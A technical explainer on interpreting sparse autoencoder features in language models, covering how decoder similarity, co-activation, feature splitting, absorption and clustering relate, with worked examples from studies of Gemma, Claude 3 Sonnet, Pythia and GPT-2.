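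A related method skips the labels and looks for the tokens closest to the feature. The model has an embedding vector for each token, the vector it starts from when it reads that token, and often these are the same size as the SAE's vectors. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, a forum post about SAEs for Google's Gemma 2B, ranks tokens by their cosine with the feature. At first the method failed, because much the same hundred or so tokens came top for every feature. These were the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings. The post corrects for this by looking for the tokens with the lowest value of

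$$\frac{(1-\cos(d_i,e_t))^p}{1-\cos(m,e_t)}$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding, *m* is the centroid and the user picks the exponent *p*. Suppose that a generic token has a cosine of 0.20 with the feature and 0.60 with the centroid, and that a relevant one has 0.15 and 0.30. With *p* = 1, the generic token gets 0.80/0.40 = 2 and the relevant one 0.85/0.70 = 1.2, so the relevant one now ranks first.

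The corrected lists were best for features that respond to a particular word or sequence of letters. They ignore context, which is a serious drawback for other features. A comment on the post describes a feature that seems to respond to numbers only when they are likely to be years, so the token "94" by itself is not especially close to it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found a similar difference. The decoder vectors of features that respond to a single token had an average cosine of 0.674 with that token's embedding, compared with 0.392 for polysemantic features and their top token. The alignment was also weaker in later layers, where a list of nearest tokens is likely to be less helpful.

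Token embeddings can also show how similar a single feature's tokens are to each other. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) takes the *k* tokens that a feature promotes most and averages the cosine over all pairs of their embeddings (45 pairs for *k* = 10). A high average suggests that the feature promotes tokens with related meanings.

### How far decoder similarity and co-activation can differ

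Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that decoder similarity does not constrain co-activation, even when the SAE reconstructs the activity perfectly.

In the first case, the model's activity always lies along one direction *g*, with a strength *z* that varies from token to token. Both features have *g* as their decoder vector. The first feature has activation *z* when *z* is at most 2, and the second does when *z* is greater than 2. On tokens with *z* = 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first feature's activations are 1, 2, 0 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0, 3 and 4. The two activations always sum to *z*, so the reconstruction is perfect. The decoder cosine is 1 and the co-activation is 0.

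The encoder described earlier couldn't produce this split, because a feature whose value rises with *z* can't switch off when *z* passes 2. A small change fixes that. Let the activity be (*z*, *c*), where *z* is between 0 and 10 and *c* is 1 in mathematical text and 0 elsewhere. Three ReLU features are enough:

| Feature | Activation | Decoder vector | In mathematical text | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
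| A | ReLU(*z* − 10*c*) | (1, 0) | 0 | *z* |
| B | ReLU(*z* + 10*c* − 10) | (1, 0) | *z* | 0 |
| C | ReLU(*c*) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction is still perfect, and A and B still have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together. A could fire on "the" in mathematics and B on "the" everywhere else.

In the second example, the activity is (*z*, *z*) on every token, and two features each copy one coordinate, so their decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reconstruction is again perfect, but now the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

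Ordinary training should produce more pairs of SAE features that have similar decoder vectors and fire separately than pairs that have perpendicular decoder vectors and always fire together. With an L1 penalty, two perpendicular features that each fire at strength *z* incur a penalty of 2*z*, while a single diagonal feature could produce the same output with a penalty of √2*z*, or about 1.4*z*. Splitting a feature into two with the same decoder vector adds no penalty, since only one of them fires at a time.

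In trained SAEs, features with similar decoder vectors usually also activate together to some extent. *The Geometry of Concepts* measured the phi coefficient between each feature and its neighbours at various ranks of cosine similarity. Closer neighbours had higher coefficients, though the pattern was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

### Disagreements in trained SAEs

Some of the clearest disagreements between measures of similarity come from comparing features across two models. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their one-layer model from different seeds, then trained an SAE on each. They couldn't compare decoder vectors, because the neurons of the two models don't correspond, so they matched features by their activations on about 41 million tokens. The Arabic-script feature and its best match in the other model had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation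 of only 0.23.

Both features strongly promote Arabic-script tokens. But these are a small part of the vocabulary, and each feature also has small, apparently random weights for thousands of unrelated tokens. The logit-weight correlation treats every token as equally important, so the noise dominates. In a more extreme case, two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both give a high weight only to the full stop that comes next.

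To reduce the noise, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a feature's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. The correlation between these products for two features is their *attribution similarity*, and it agreed closely with activation similarity. The low logit-weight correlations therefore reflected a weakness of the measure more than a difference in the features' functions.

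The replication mentioned above found a different kind of disagreement. About 60% of its features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% having a cosine above 0.95 with the group's average. On one token, 95% of them fired at once. Yet their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions, so a search by decoder similarity would have missed the group. The rare features also didn't seem to have a clear meaning. Encoder similarity and co-activation revealed what was probably a fault in training.

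### What counts as close

Every feature has ten nearest neighbours, whether or not any of them is close. To tell, one has to know how large a cosine could arise by chance. Suppose that two directions are drawn at random in a space of *n* dimensions. We can rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, and the cosine is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's *n* coordinates add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/*n*. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

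$$\sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

In 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that the angles between many random directions are nearly normally distributed when *n* is large, and derives the distribution of the smallest angle. The table gives typical values for three dictionary sizes.

| Features | Dimensions | Standard deviation | One feature's best match | Closest pair in the set |
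|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.044 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 32,768 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The closest pair is much closer than a typical best match because there are so many pairs, about 537 million in the second row. The number of dimensions matters more than the number of features. A cosine of 0.16 would be ordinary for a best match in the first row but is ten standard deviations from zero in the other two rows. The first row has the same number of dimensions as Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary.

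He and colleagues generated random directions for the two larger dictionaries and got the same closest pairs, 0.09 and 0.10. They also calculated a more cautious threshold,

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{12\ln F}{n}}$$

where *F* is the number of features. The chance that any random pair exceeds it is only about 2/*F*. For 32,768 features, the threshold is 0.174.

They then applied this baseline to a feature from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B that fires on historical events harmful to humanity. They took the six features most similar to it from each of two SAEs with 32,768 features, and the 24 most similar from one with 131,072 features. GPT-4o described the strongest activations of all 36, and the descriptions shared a theme of wars, pandemics and other disasters. The least similar pair among the 36 had a cosine of 0.28, three times that of the closest random pair.

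Some similarity among the 36 features is expected, because He and colleagues chose them all for their similarity to the same feature. If two vectors each have a cosine of *c* with a third and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is $c^2$. Features with a cosine of 0.53 to the original would therefore have cosines of about 0.28 with one another, even if they had nothing else in common. The result is good evidence that the original feature has genuine neighbours, but weaker evidence that the 36 features form a group of their own.

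### Why the random baseline is too easy to beat

The baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly over all *n* dimensions, but a model's activity varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. An SAE's decoder vectors are unlikely to point along the directions with little variation. Suppose that a model has 4,096 dimensions but nearly all of its variation lies in 100 of them. Cosines between random directions within those 100 would have a standard deviation of 0.1. Among 32,768 such directions, a typical feature's best match would have a cosine of about 0.40 and the closest pair would reach 0.55, so a cosine of 0.28 between two features would be unremarkable.

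A shared component has a similar effect. If every decoder vector has a cosine of 0.4 with some common direction, that direction adds about 0.16 to the cosine between any two of them, whatever they represent. The same unevenness put certain tokens at the top of every list in the forum post.

Real features tend to be closer to their nearest neighbours than the baseline predicts. For SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found that the cosines between features and their nearest neighbours were well above those for random directions, though few were extremely high. Cai and colleagues suggest using the smallest angle to test whether a set of vectors is spread evenly. A decoder whose features are closer than the baseline predicts fails this test, but this doesn't prove that any particular pair of features is related.

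A fairer baseline for a neighbour's cosine is the cosine between random pairs from the same dictionary, or between artificial vectors with the same average and the same spread in each direction as the real ones. Even then, a high cosine only shows which features are worth reading. He et al. warn that cosine similarity does not directly measure similarity in meaning, although features that were close in their study tended to have similar interpretations.

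### Features that tile a continuous quantity

Michaud and colleagues looked at nearest neighbours in Gemma Scope to find out whether many features lie close together because they divide up a single continuous quantity.

A circle is the simplest case. A model might represent the time of day as a point on a circle, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. When Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, each feature fired on a short arc, and together the features covered the circle. SAEs with more features used shorter arcs. With four evenly spaced features, neighbouring decoder vectors are 90 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0. The cosine rises to 0.71 with eight features and 0.97 with 24.

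A list of neighbours can therefore leave out features that represent the same quantity. With 24 features, a cut-off of 0.7 would pick out the three nearest on either side and exclude a feature six places away, which is perpendicular to the original feature. The six neighbours would look like a group, but the choice of cut-off would determine its boundary.

It isn't clear how common tiling is in language models. If it were widespread, many features should have neighbours with cosines close to 1, but in Gemma Scope only a small number do. Most of the live features with a dead near-duplicate weren't typical SAE features, and many fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile some underlying quantity and one of two features that had come too close then died during training, but they have no firm explanation.

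Their other experiments suggest that tiling may be limited. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle, which they consider more realistic, adding features beyond about two per dimension stopped improving the SAEs. For a circle, that means four features, probably pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes. The cosine between any two would be 0 or −1, so a nearest-neighbour search would miss their connection. In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, by contrast, a sizeable share of features did have very close neighbours. These could be tiles or plain duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent.

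### What a two-dimensional map distorts

Researchers often draw a dictionary as a map, with each feature as a dot and similar features close together. Bricken and colleagues and He and colleagues both used UMAP, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points in a plane so that linked ones stay close. For vectors of length 1, it makes no difference to the links whether UMAP uses cosines or ordinary distances, because

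$$\|u-v\|^2=2-2\cos(u,v)$$

and so the two always rank neighbours in the same order.

A two-dimensional map cannot preserve the rest of the geometry. In a plane, at most five points can all be closer to a central point than to one another, because the angles between adjacent points, measured at the centre, must each exceed 60 degrees and add up to 360. In thousands of dimensions, a broad feature can have hundreds of neighbours that are all closer to it than to each other. A map has to push some of these neighbours together, which creates apparent subgroups, or move some away from the broad feature.

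UMAP also adjusts for how crowded each region is, so a tight group of near-duplicates can take up as much room on the map as a loose group of vaguely related features. Distances between separate groups mean little, and they can change with the number of neighbours or the random starting point. In He and colleagues' map, features for large wars are together in one corner, apart from those for pandemics and financial crises. Checking whether the war features are closer to one another than to the rest requires computing the cosines between the original vectors.

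## What the neighbours say about a feature

A list of neighbours can show which similar concepts have their own features and how the original feature differs from them. Templeton and colleagues explored three neighbourhoods in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, using decoder similarity.

### Three neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

The near neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature represent particular places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, the park at the bridge's southern end. Features further away represent Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, and those further still represent tourist regions abroad, such as the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. Anthropic's summary of the study also lists Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*,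 Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco.

The neighbours make it less likely that this is a feature for large suspension bridges that responds most strongly to a famous one, a possibility the label alone leaves open. The neighbours that the two accounts name are connected with San Francisco, California or tourism, and none is another bridge. Alcatraz also has its own feature, so there is no need to widen the bridge feature's label to "San Francisco landmarks", even though it fires weakly on other landmarks in the city.

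The neighbours of an immunology feature form several groups on the study's map. One group is about people with weakened immune systems. Features for specific diseases such as colds and flu lie on one side of it, followed by features for immune responses and then for the organs involved. Features for antibodies and vaccines lie on the other side. A group for immunity in legal and social contexts is well apart from all of these.

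The label "immunology" does not suggest this last group. Legal immunity might be a neighbour because it shares the word "immunity", or because both kinds of immunity are forms of protection. A researcher could test this with sentences that describe legal immunity without using the word, such as "she could not be prosecuted". If the legal features fire on these sentences, the shared word is probably not the whole explanation.

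The features near an inner conflict feature don't separate into clear groups, but different areas have different themes. Features for balancing trade-offs are near features for opposing principles and legal conflict, while those for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt are further away. Anthropic also mentions features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22". These neighbours suggest a theme of incompatible demands, which is broader than the emotional conflict a reader would probably infer from the label alone. A useful check would be whether the feature also fires on text about, say, a judge weighing two principles.

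Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance between decoder vectors corresponds roughly to how closely concepts are related. However, they chose the three examples themselves and didn't count how many neighbours were unrelated. The neighbours' labels can also be wrong.

### Feature splitting

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three reconstruct the same activity, so a researcher can compare decoder vectors across them. The smallest dictionary has a feature for San Francisco. In the same region, the middle one has two features and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. This is an example of *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones that lie close to it.

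Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model a family of related concepts as vectors that share a direction:

$$u_i=v+\alpha r_i$$

Here *v* is the shared direction, $r_i$ is the part that belongs only to concept *i*, and α is the size of that part. The vectors *v* and $r_i$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each concept therefore has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$ with the shared direction and $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ with each of the other concepts. These are 0.89 and 0.80 when α is 0.5, and 0.71 and 0.50 when α is 1. A broad feature from a small dictionary should be closer to each of the narrow features than the narrow features are to one another.

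The model also shows when narrow features are worth having. Suppose that every active feature adds λ to the loss. If only one concept from the family is present, its own feature reconstructs the activity exactly, while a broad feature with the direction *v* leaves an error of α². Both use one active feature, so the narrow one is better. But if *k* concepts are present on the same token, *k* narrow features cost λ*k*, while one broad feature costs λ + α²*k*. The broad feature is cheaper when

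$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

With α = 1, this threshold is 2 for two concepts and 1.33 for four. If a dictionary has enough room, then, concepts that seldom occur together should get narrow features. (The study calls the use of the broad feature alone "absorption", a word that usually means something else, as explained below.)

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M, using families of nouns such as fruits. They measured how strongly each dictionary favoured a family's shared direction over its individual members. On held-out families, the order matched the theory's prediction, with partial correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. But they had chosen a different statistic for each of these layers, and the pattern was absent in layer 3.

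Co-activation can be low even when narrow features together account for all of a broad feature's firings. Suvorikova and colleagues consider narrow features that divide a broad feature's firings without overlap and fire at the same strengths. Each narrow feature's co-activation with the broad feature is then the square root of its share of the broad feature's total squared activation. Eleven features with equal shares would each score only √(1/11), or about 0.30.

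Larger dictionaries also contain features that don't come from a split. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, but the closest features in the smallest dictionary seem unrelated to earthquakes. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tell the two cases apart by adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the feature adds something the smaller SAE was missing, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already covered that part of the activity and the combined one counts it twice.

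For two GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, the decoder vectors predicted fairly well whether adding a feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one would reduce reconstruction error. Features tended to reduce the error if their highest cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and to increase it if the similarity was above 0.7. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features were new. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, so the right value depends on the SAE.

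If a neighbour you expected is missing, the model may still represent that concept. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They also found that a concept has a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training data is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably not have its own feature.

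### Reading features side by side: the base64 family

Sometimes a feature makes sense only when compared with its neighbours. The clearest example, from Bricken and colleagues, involves base64, a way of writing any data, such as an image or text, with 64 ordinary characters. In base64, "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=".

In their 512-feature dictionary, a single feature seems to fire on every token of base64 strings. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, three features fire on base64, but each covers only part of it. Someone who studied just one of them would see a base64 feature with unexplained gaps. The researchers worked out the differences in three steps:

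1. **They compared where the features fire.** Together, the three seem to cover everything that the single feature covered. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits, but the last had no obvious rule.
2. **They compared the features' effects on the output.** The letter and digit features make largely the same tokens more likely, except that the digit feature gives much less weight to digits. This is probably because of how the model splits text. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so after a token made of digits, the next one has to be something else.
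3. **They decoded the strongest examples.** The remaining feature responded particularly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Its other top examples also contained stretches that decode to readable text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit features did.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for long readable stretches. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable characters in ASCII, the standard code for English text. A string of 24 random base64 characters encodes 18 bytes, and all of these would be printable about once in 56 million tries. (The researchers chose the start and end of each stretch to get as many printable characters as possible, so short matches would be less convincing.)

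The label "base64" fits all three features, so testing it on just one would give no reason to decode the strings. It was worth looking further because two other features had the same label. The same approach can work for any group of features that share a label. Researchers can check what the features cover together, then look for a property that only one of them has. The smaller dictionary helps by showing that the features belong together. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the base64 family is even larger.

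### Features that merge

Features can merge as well as split in larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues traced three features for technical writing from their smallest dictionary into larger ones, linking features with similar activations. The links didn't form a neat tree, because one narrow feature could be linked to several broader ones. The narrow features also predict different words. One for abstract algebra and topology makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely after "the", while one for gravitation and field theory raises the probability of "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". Some features distinguish "the" from "a", because slightly different nouns follow each.

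Leask and colleagues explain merging with an example about colours and shapes. A small dictionary might have features for three colours and three shapes, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, and then a blue square activates only one. Sparsity therefore favours the merged features, even if the language model represents colour and shape separately.

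Merging can make a list of neighbours look incoherent. Suppose all the colours and shapes are at right angles to one another and contribute equally to the merged features. The feature for "blue square" then has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square" in the smaller dictionary. Its closest neighbours in its own dictionary are the other blue shapes and the other squares, all at 0.50. "Blue circle" and "red square" are both on that list but have a cosine of 0 with each other. When a list seems to mix unrelated things, a researcher can check whether it contains two coherent groups, each sharing a different part of the feature.

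Leask and colleagues looked for such parts directly by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of about four vectors from a dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One of its neighbours might therefore be close because both relate to physics, because both relate to Germany or only because both involve words with the same capital letter.

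A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so they miss much of what distinguishes one feature from another.

### Absorption

When a feature splits completely, the larger dictionary no longer contains the broad version. In *absorption*, the broad feature remains but stops firing on some of the text its label describes, because a narrower feature fires there instead.

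Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered this while looking for features that represent a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with "S", but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead.

To check whether feature 1085 was also supplying the first letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose direction in activation space marks words that start with "S". Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect was no longer significant when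 the researchers first removed the probe's direction from feature 1085's decoder vector.

Sparsity explains why this happens. Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *t* the direction for everything else about "short", so that the activity on "short" is *s* + *t*. An SAE could reconstruct this with two active features, one for *s* and one for *t*. But it can get the same result with one active feature instead of two, by keeping the "starts with S" feature off and using a feature whose decoder vector is *s* + *t*. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped firing whenever the specific one was present.

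If *s* and *t* are perpendicular and equally long, the absorbing feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, and a search for neighbours would find it. Feature 1085 contains so little of the "starts with S" direction that such a search might well miss it. It is safer to start from the gap:

1. Collect text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature.
2. List the features that fire on that text.
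3. Check whether any of them has a decoder vector that points partly in the general feature's direction.
4. Ablate those features to see whether they supply the missing concept.

If one of them does, the general feature's label is still correct, but its description should mention the exception. The Arabic-script feature that doesn't fire on "al-", where another Arabic-script feature does, may be a case of absorption or ordinary splitting. The ablation would help distinguish the two.

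Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general features didn't fire at all and one other feature clearly had the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, reports that absorption is often partial, meaning that the general feature still fires weakly and other features make up the rest. This is another possible cause of weak activations, since the concept may be fully present but mostly represented by a different feature.

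In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) found that a feature can stop firing on some of its words when the dictionary is larger. For a model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature dictionary has a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". The closest equivalent in a 1,000-feature dictionary no longer fires on "Lily", which has its own feature.

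To solve this, they train several dictionaries nested inside one another. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activity by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536, so the early features can't leave gaps for the later ones to fill. At 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%. Features in the nested SAEs also had lower cosines with their nearest neighbours, so a cosine that is ordinary in one type of SAE may be unusually high in another.

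*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run. *C²R* (2026) takes a different approach to splitting and absorption, attributing both to training that enforces sparsity for each input separately. It reduces them by encouraging consistency across inputs.

### Clusters and larger structure

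A researcher can also cluster all the features in a dictionary at once. The HDBSCAN algorithm groups points where they are densely packed and labels the rest as noise. In SAEs for GPT-2, it finds some clear families of decoder vectors, including 17 features for compass directions, a group for different uses of the word "side", and a group for the days of the week plus "yesterday". But even in the best layer of GPT-2, it puts only about 35% of features into clusters, and in Gemma 2 2B it labels over 90% as noise in every layer. Features labelled as noise may still have meaningful neighbours, but they don't belong to a dense group under the settings used.

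*The Geometry of Concepts* looked at a larger scale and tested whether features that fire in the same documents also lie in the same region of activation space. The researchers ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with about 16,000 features. They counted two features as occurring together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Using only these counts, they divided the features into groups called lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

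To compare the lobes with the decoder vectors, they grouped the features again, this time by cosine similarity, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector. The results were 954 and 74 standard deviations above those for randomised data. These figures rule out chance but don't show how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 independent data points, even a correlation of 0.1 would be about 13 standard deviations from zero. The lobes are also so broad that knowing a feature's lobe would add little to its description.

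The study also measured how unevenly the decoder vectors are spread. The variance along successive principal directions (the directions of greatest spread) follows a power law. In layer 12, the exponent is −0.47, so the hundredth direction has about a ninth of the variance of the first. In layer 0, where the exponent is −0.24, the hundredth direction has about a third.

At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Among SAE features they found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's activity for known pairs of words, such as countries and their capitals. Irrelevant differences hid the pattern, especially word length ("Switzerland" is much longer than the other words in its group). Removing these differences made the parallelograms much clearer. Word length could also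 affect nearest neighbours, by bringing together features that share only a superficial property.

### Related, similar in effect, or the same?

Two features can be close because their meanings are related, because they have similar effects on the output, or because the SAE has learned the same feature twice. The table shows what to expect in each case.

| Reason for closeness | Where the features fire | Effects on the output | What the neighbour adds |
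|---|---|---|---|
| Related meaning | On related but different text | May differ | A contrast that narrows the label |
| Similar effect | Possibly on quite different text | Largely the same | Information about the feature's output |
| Duplicate | On the same tokens | The same | Nothing |

Features with related meanings can also promote the same tokens. The letter and digit features for base64 are related in meaning and promote mostly the same tokens. Features that fire on full stops in different kinds of text should likewise all make a space and a capital letter more likely next. If Bricken and colleagues are right that promoting the same tokens makes decoder vectors similar, two features can also be neighbours when the texts they fire on have little in common.

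Barez and colleagues list other causes of duplicates: too little pressure towards sparsity, unbalanced training data and training that settles on a poor solution. They recommend checking co-activation as well as cosine similarity, since duplicates tend to fire together.

Even then, it can be unclear whether two features are duplicates or just close relatives. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) measured the Jaccard similarity between features and their closest siblings in SAEs for image models. It was above 0.5 for about 1,700 features in the CLIP SAE and about 700 in the DINO SAE, and the paper describes these features as potentially redundant. But at a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, only one of the two features fires on half of the inputs that activate either, and these inputs could reveal a real difference.

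A fixed cosine threshold can't settle whether two features are the same. Lim and colleagues treat features from different training runs as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. That may be reasonable for matching whole dictionaries, but in the example with colours and shapes, it would also count "blue square" and "blue" as the same feature.

Poor training settings can mix correlated concepts and also make unrelated features look close. In the artificial data of *Sparse but Wrong*, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of features was lowest when the SAE had the correct number of active features, and higher with too many or too few. Nobody knows the correct number for a real language model, but a researcher can compare SAEs with different levels of sparsity. If two features are close in only one of these SAEs, the training settings are a likely cause.

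## Testing whether neighbours are really related

A list of neighbours suggests how features might be related, which an analyst can check with three tests, each more demanding than the last. The first is to record whether the features fire together. The second is to remove a feature and measure what changes. The third is to train the SAE again from a different seed and look for the same features.

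### Do neighbours fire together?

Lim and colleagues took features that recur across training runs of SAEs on Pythia-70M. They correlated each one's activations with those of four other features:

- its best match in an SAE trained from a different seed
- its second-best match in that SAE
- its nearest neighbour in its own SAE
- a random feature that fires about as often.

The median correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for each of the other three. By this measure, a feature has hardly more in common with its nearest neighbour than with a random feature.

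A simple case shows what these correlations mean. If two features each fire at a constant strength on 1% of tokens, and a share *q* of the first one's firings coincide with the second's, their correlation is

$$r=\frac{q-0.01}{0.99}$$

A correlation of 0.90 therefore means that about 90% of the firings coincide, and 0.03 means that about 4% do.

Sparse training tends to make features with similar decoder vectors fire on different tokens. Suppose two features have decoder vectors with a cosine of 0.8 and fire on the same token at strengths 1.2 and 0.8. A single feature pointing halfway between them could replace both, with a squared error of only 0.4% of the squared length of their sum. If the vectors were perpendicular, the error would be 3.8%. In a TopK SAE, merging the features would also free one of the *k* places on that token. Keeping two close features is therefore wasteful if they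 usually fire together, whereas features that fire on different tokens never take up two places at once.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a related condition for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty. For a pair of features, the condition implies that

$$\cos(d_1,d_2)\le 1-\frac{m}{\mu}$$

where μ is the second feature's mean strength over all tokens and *m* is its lowest strength on tokens where the first is off. If both features are sometimes off at once, *m* is 0 and they can be as close as they like. If the second always fires at half its mean strength or more when the first is off, their cosine can't exceed 0.5. The theory also rules out a feature that fires only when another one does, which is why absorption happens.

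The theory doesn't fully explain the correlations near zero. Under the theory, close features can often fire together, provided they also switch off together. It also assumes an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, while Lim and colleagues used TopK. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions on their training data but increasingly violate them on data that differs from it, so this test is best run on text similar to the training data.

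Features that never fire on the same token can still be closely related. For example, features for "quotient" and "subgroup" would fire on different words of the same algebra textbook. If each fired twice in every block of algebra and nowhere else, but always on different tokens, their correlation would be 1 across blocks and slightly negative across tokens. *The Geometry of Concepts* found that features that occur together in blocks of 256 tokens tend to lie in the same broad region.

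Both correlations are therefore worth computing. Two features that fire in the same blocks but on different tokens probably represent alternatives within one topic. Two that share neither blocks nor tokens may still have similar effects on the output, like features for full stops in different kinds of text. Two that share most of their tokens may be duplicates, though Lim and colleagues found almost no near-duplicates in their SAEs. Block counts need a control, such as a random feature with the same density, because a feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens will appear in 92% of 256-token blocks.

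### Does closeness predict a causal effect?

An analyst learns little from removing two neighbours and comparing the changes token by token if the neighbours never fire together, because their causal similarity, as Suvorikova and colleagues define it, is then zero. The analyst can avoid this by adding each decoder vector to the same texts at the same strength and comparing the outputs.

Cosine similarity might also predict which features influence one another. Droste and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. They trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7, on the update that layer 8's MLP (its feed-forward part) adds, and on the residual stream after layer 8. They then looked for triples in which a feature from the earlier stream and a feature from the update together predict a feature in the later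 stream:

1. Over 20 million tokens, measure how much more strongly the later feature fires when both of the others are active than each of them alone would predict.
2. Discard triples with too few examples.
3. Where the earlier feature and the update feature both fire, remove the update feature's contribution and measure the change in the later feature.

They called an effect strong if the later feature's mean activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. As a check, they repeated the experiment on a second model, Gemma 3 4B, but removed features only for the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 triples.

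| | Pythia-160M | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

One cosine compares the later feature with the earlier feature, and the other compares it with the update feature. In Pythia, an analyst who looked only at pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7 would miss 88% of the strong effects.

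But a strong effect was much more likely when the cosine was high. Of the 3,211 Pythia triples in which the update and later features had a cosine of at least 0.7, 2,254 (70%) showed a strong effect, compared with 14% of the other triples. In those 2,254 triples, the update feature probably writes the later feature directly, but they make up only 6% of all strong effects.

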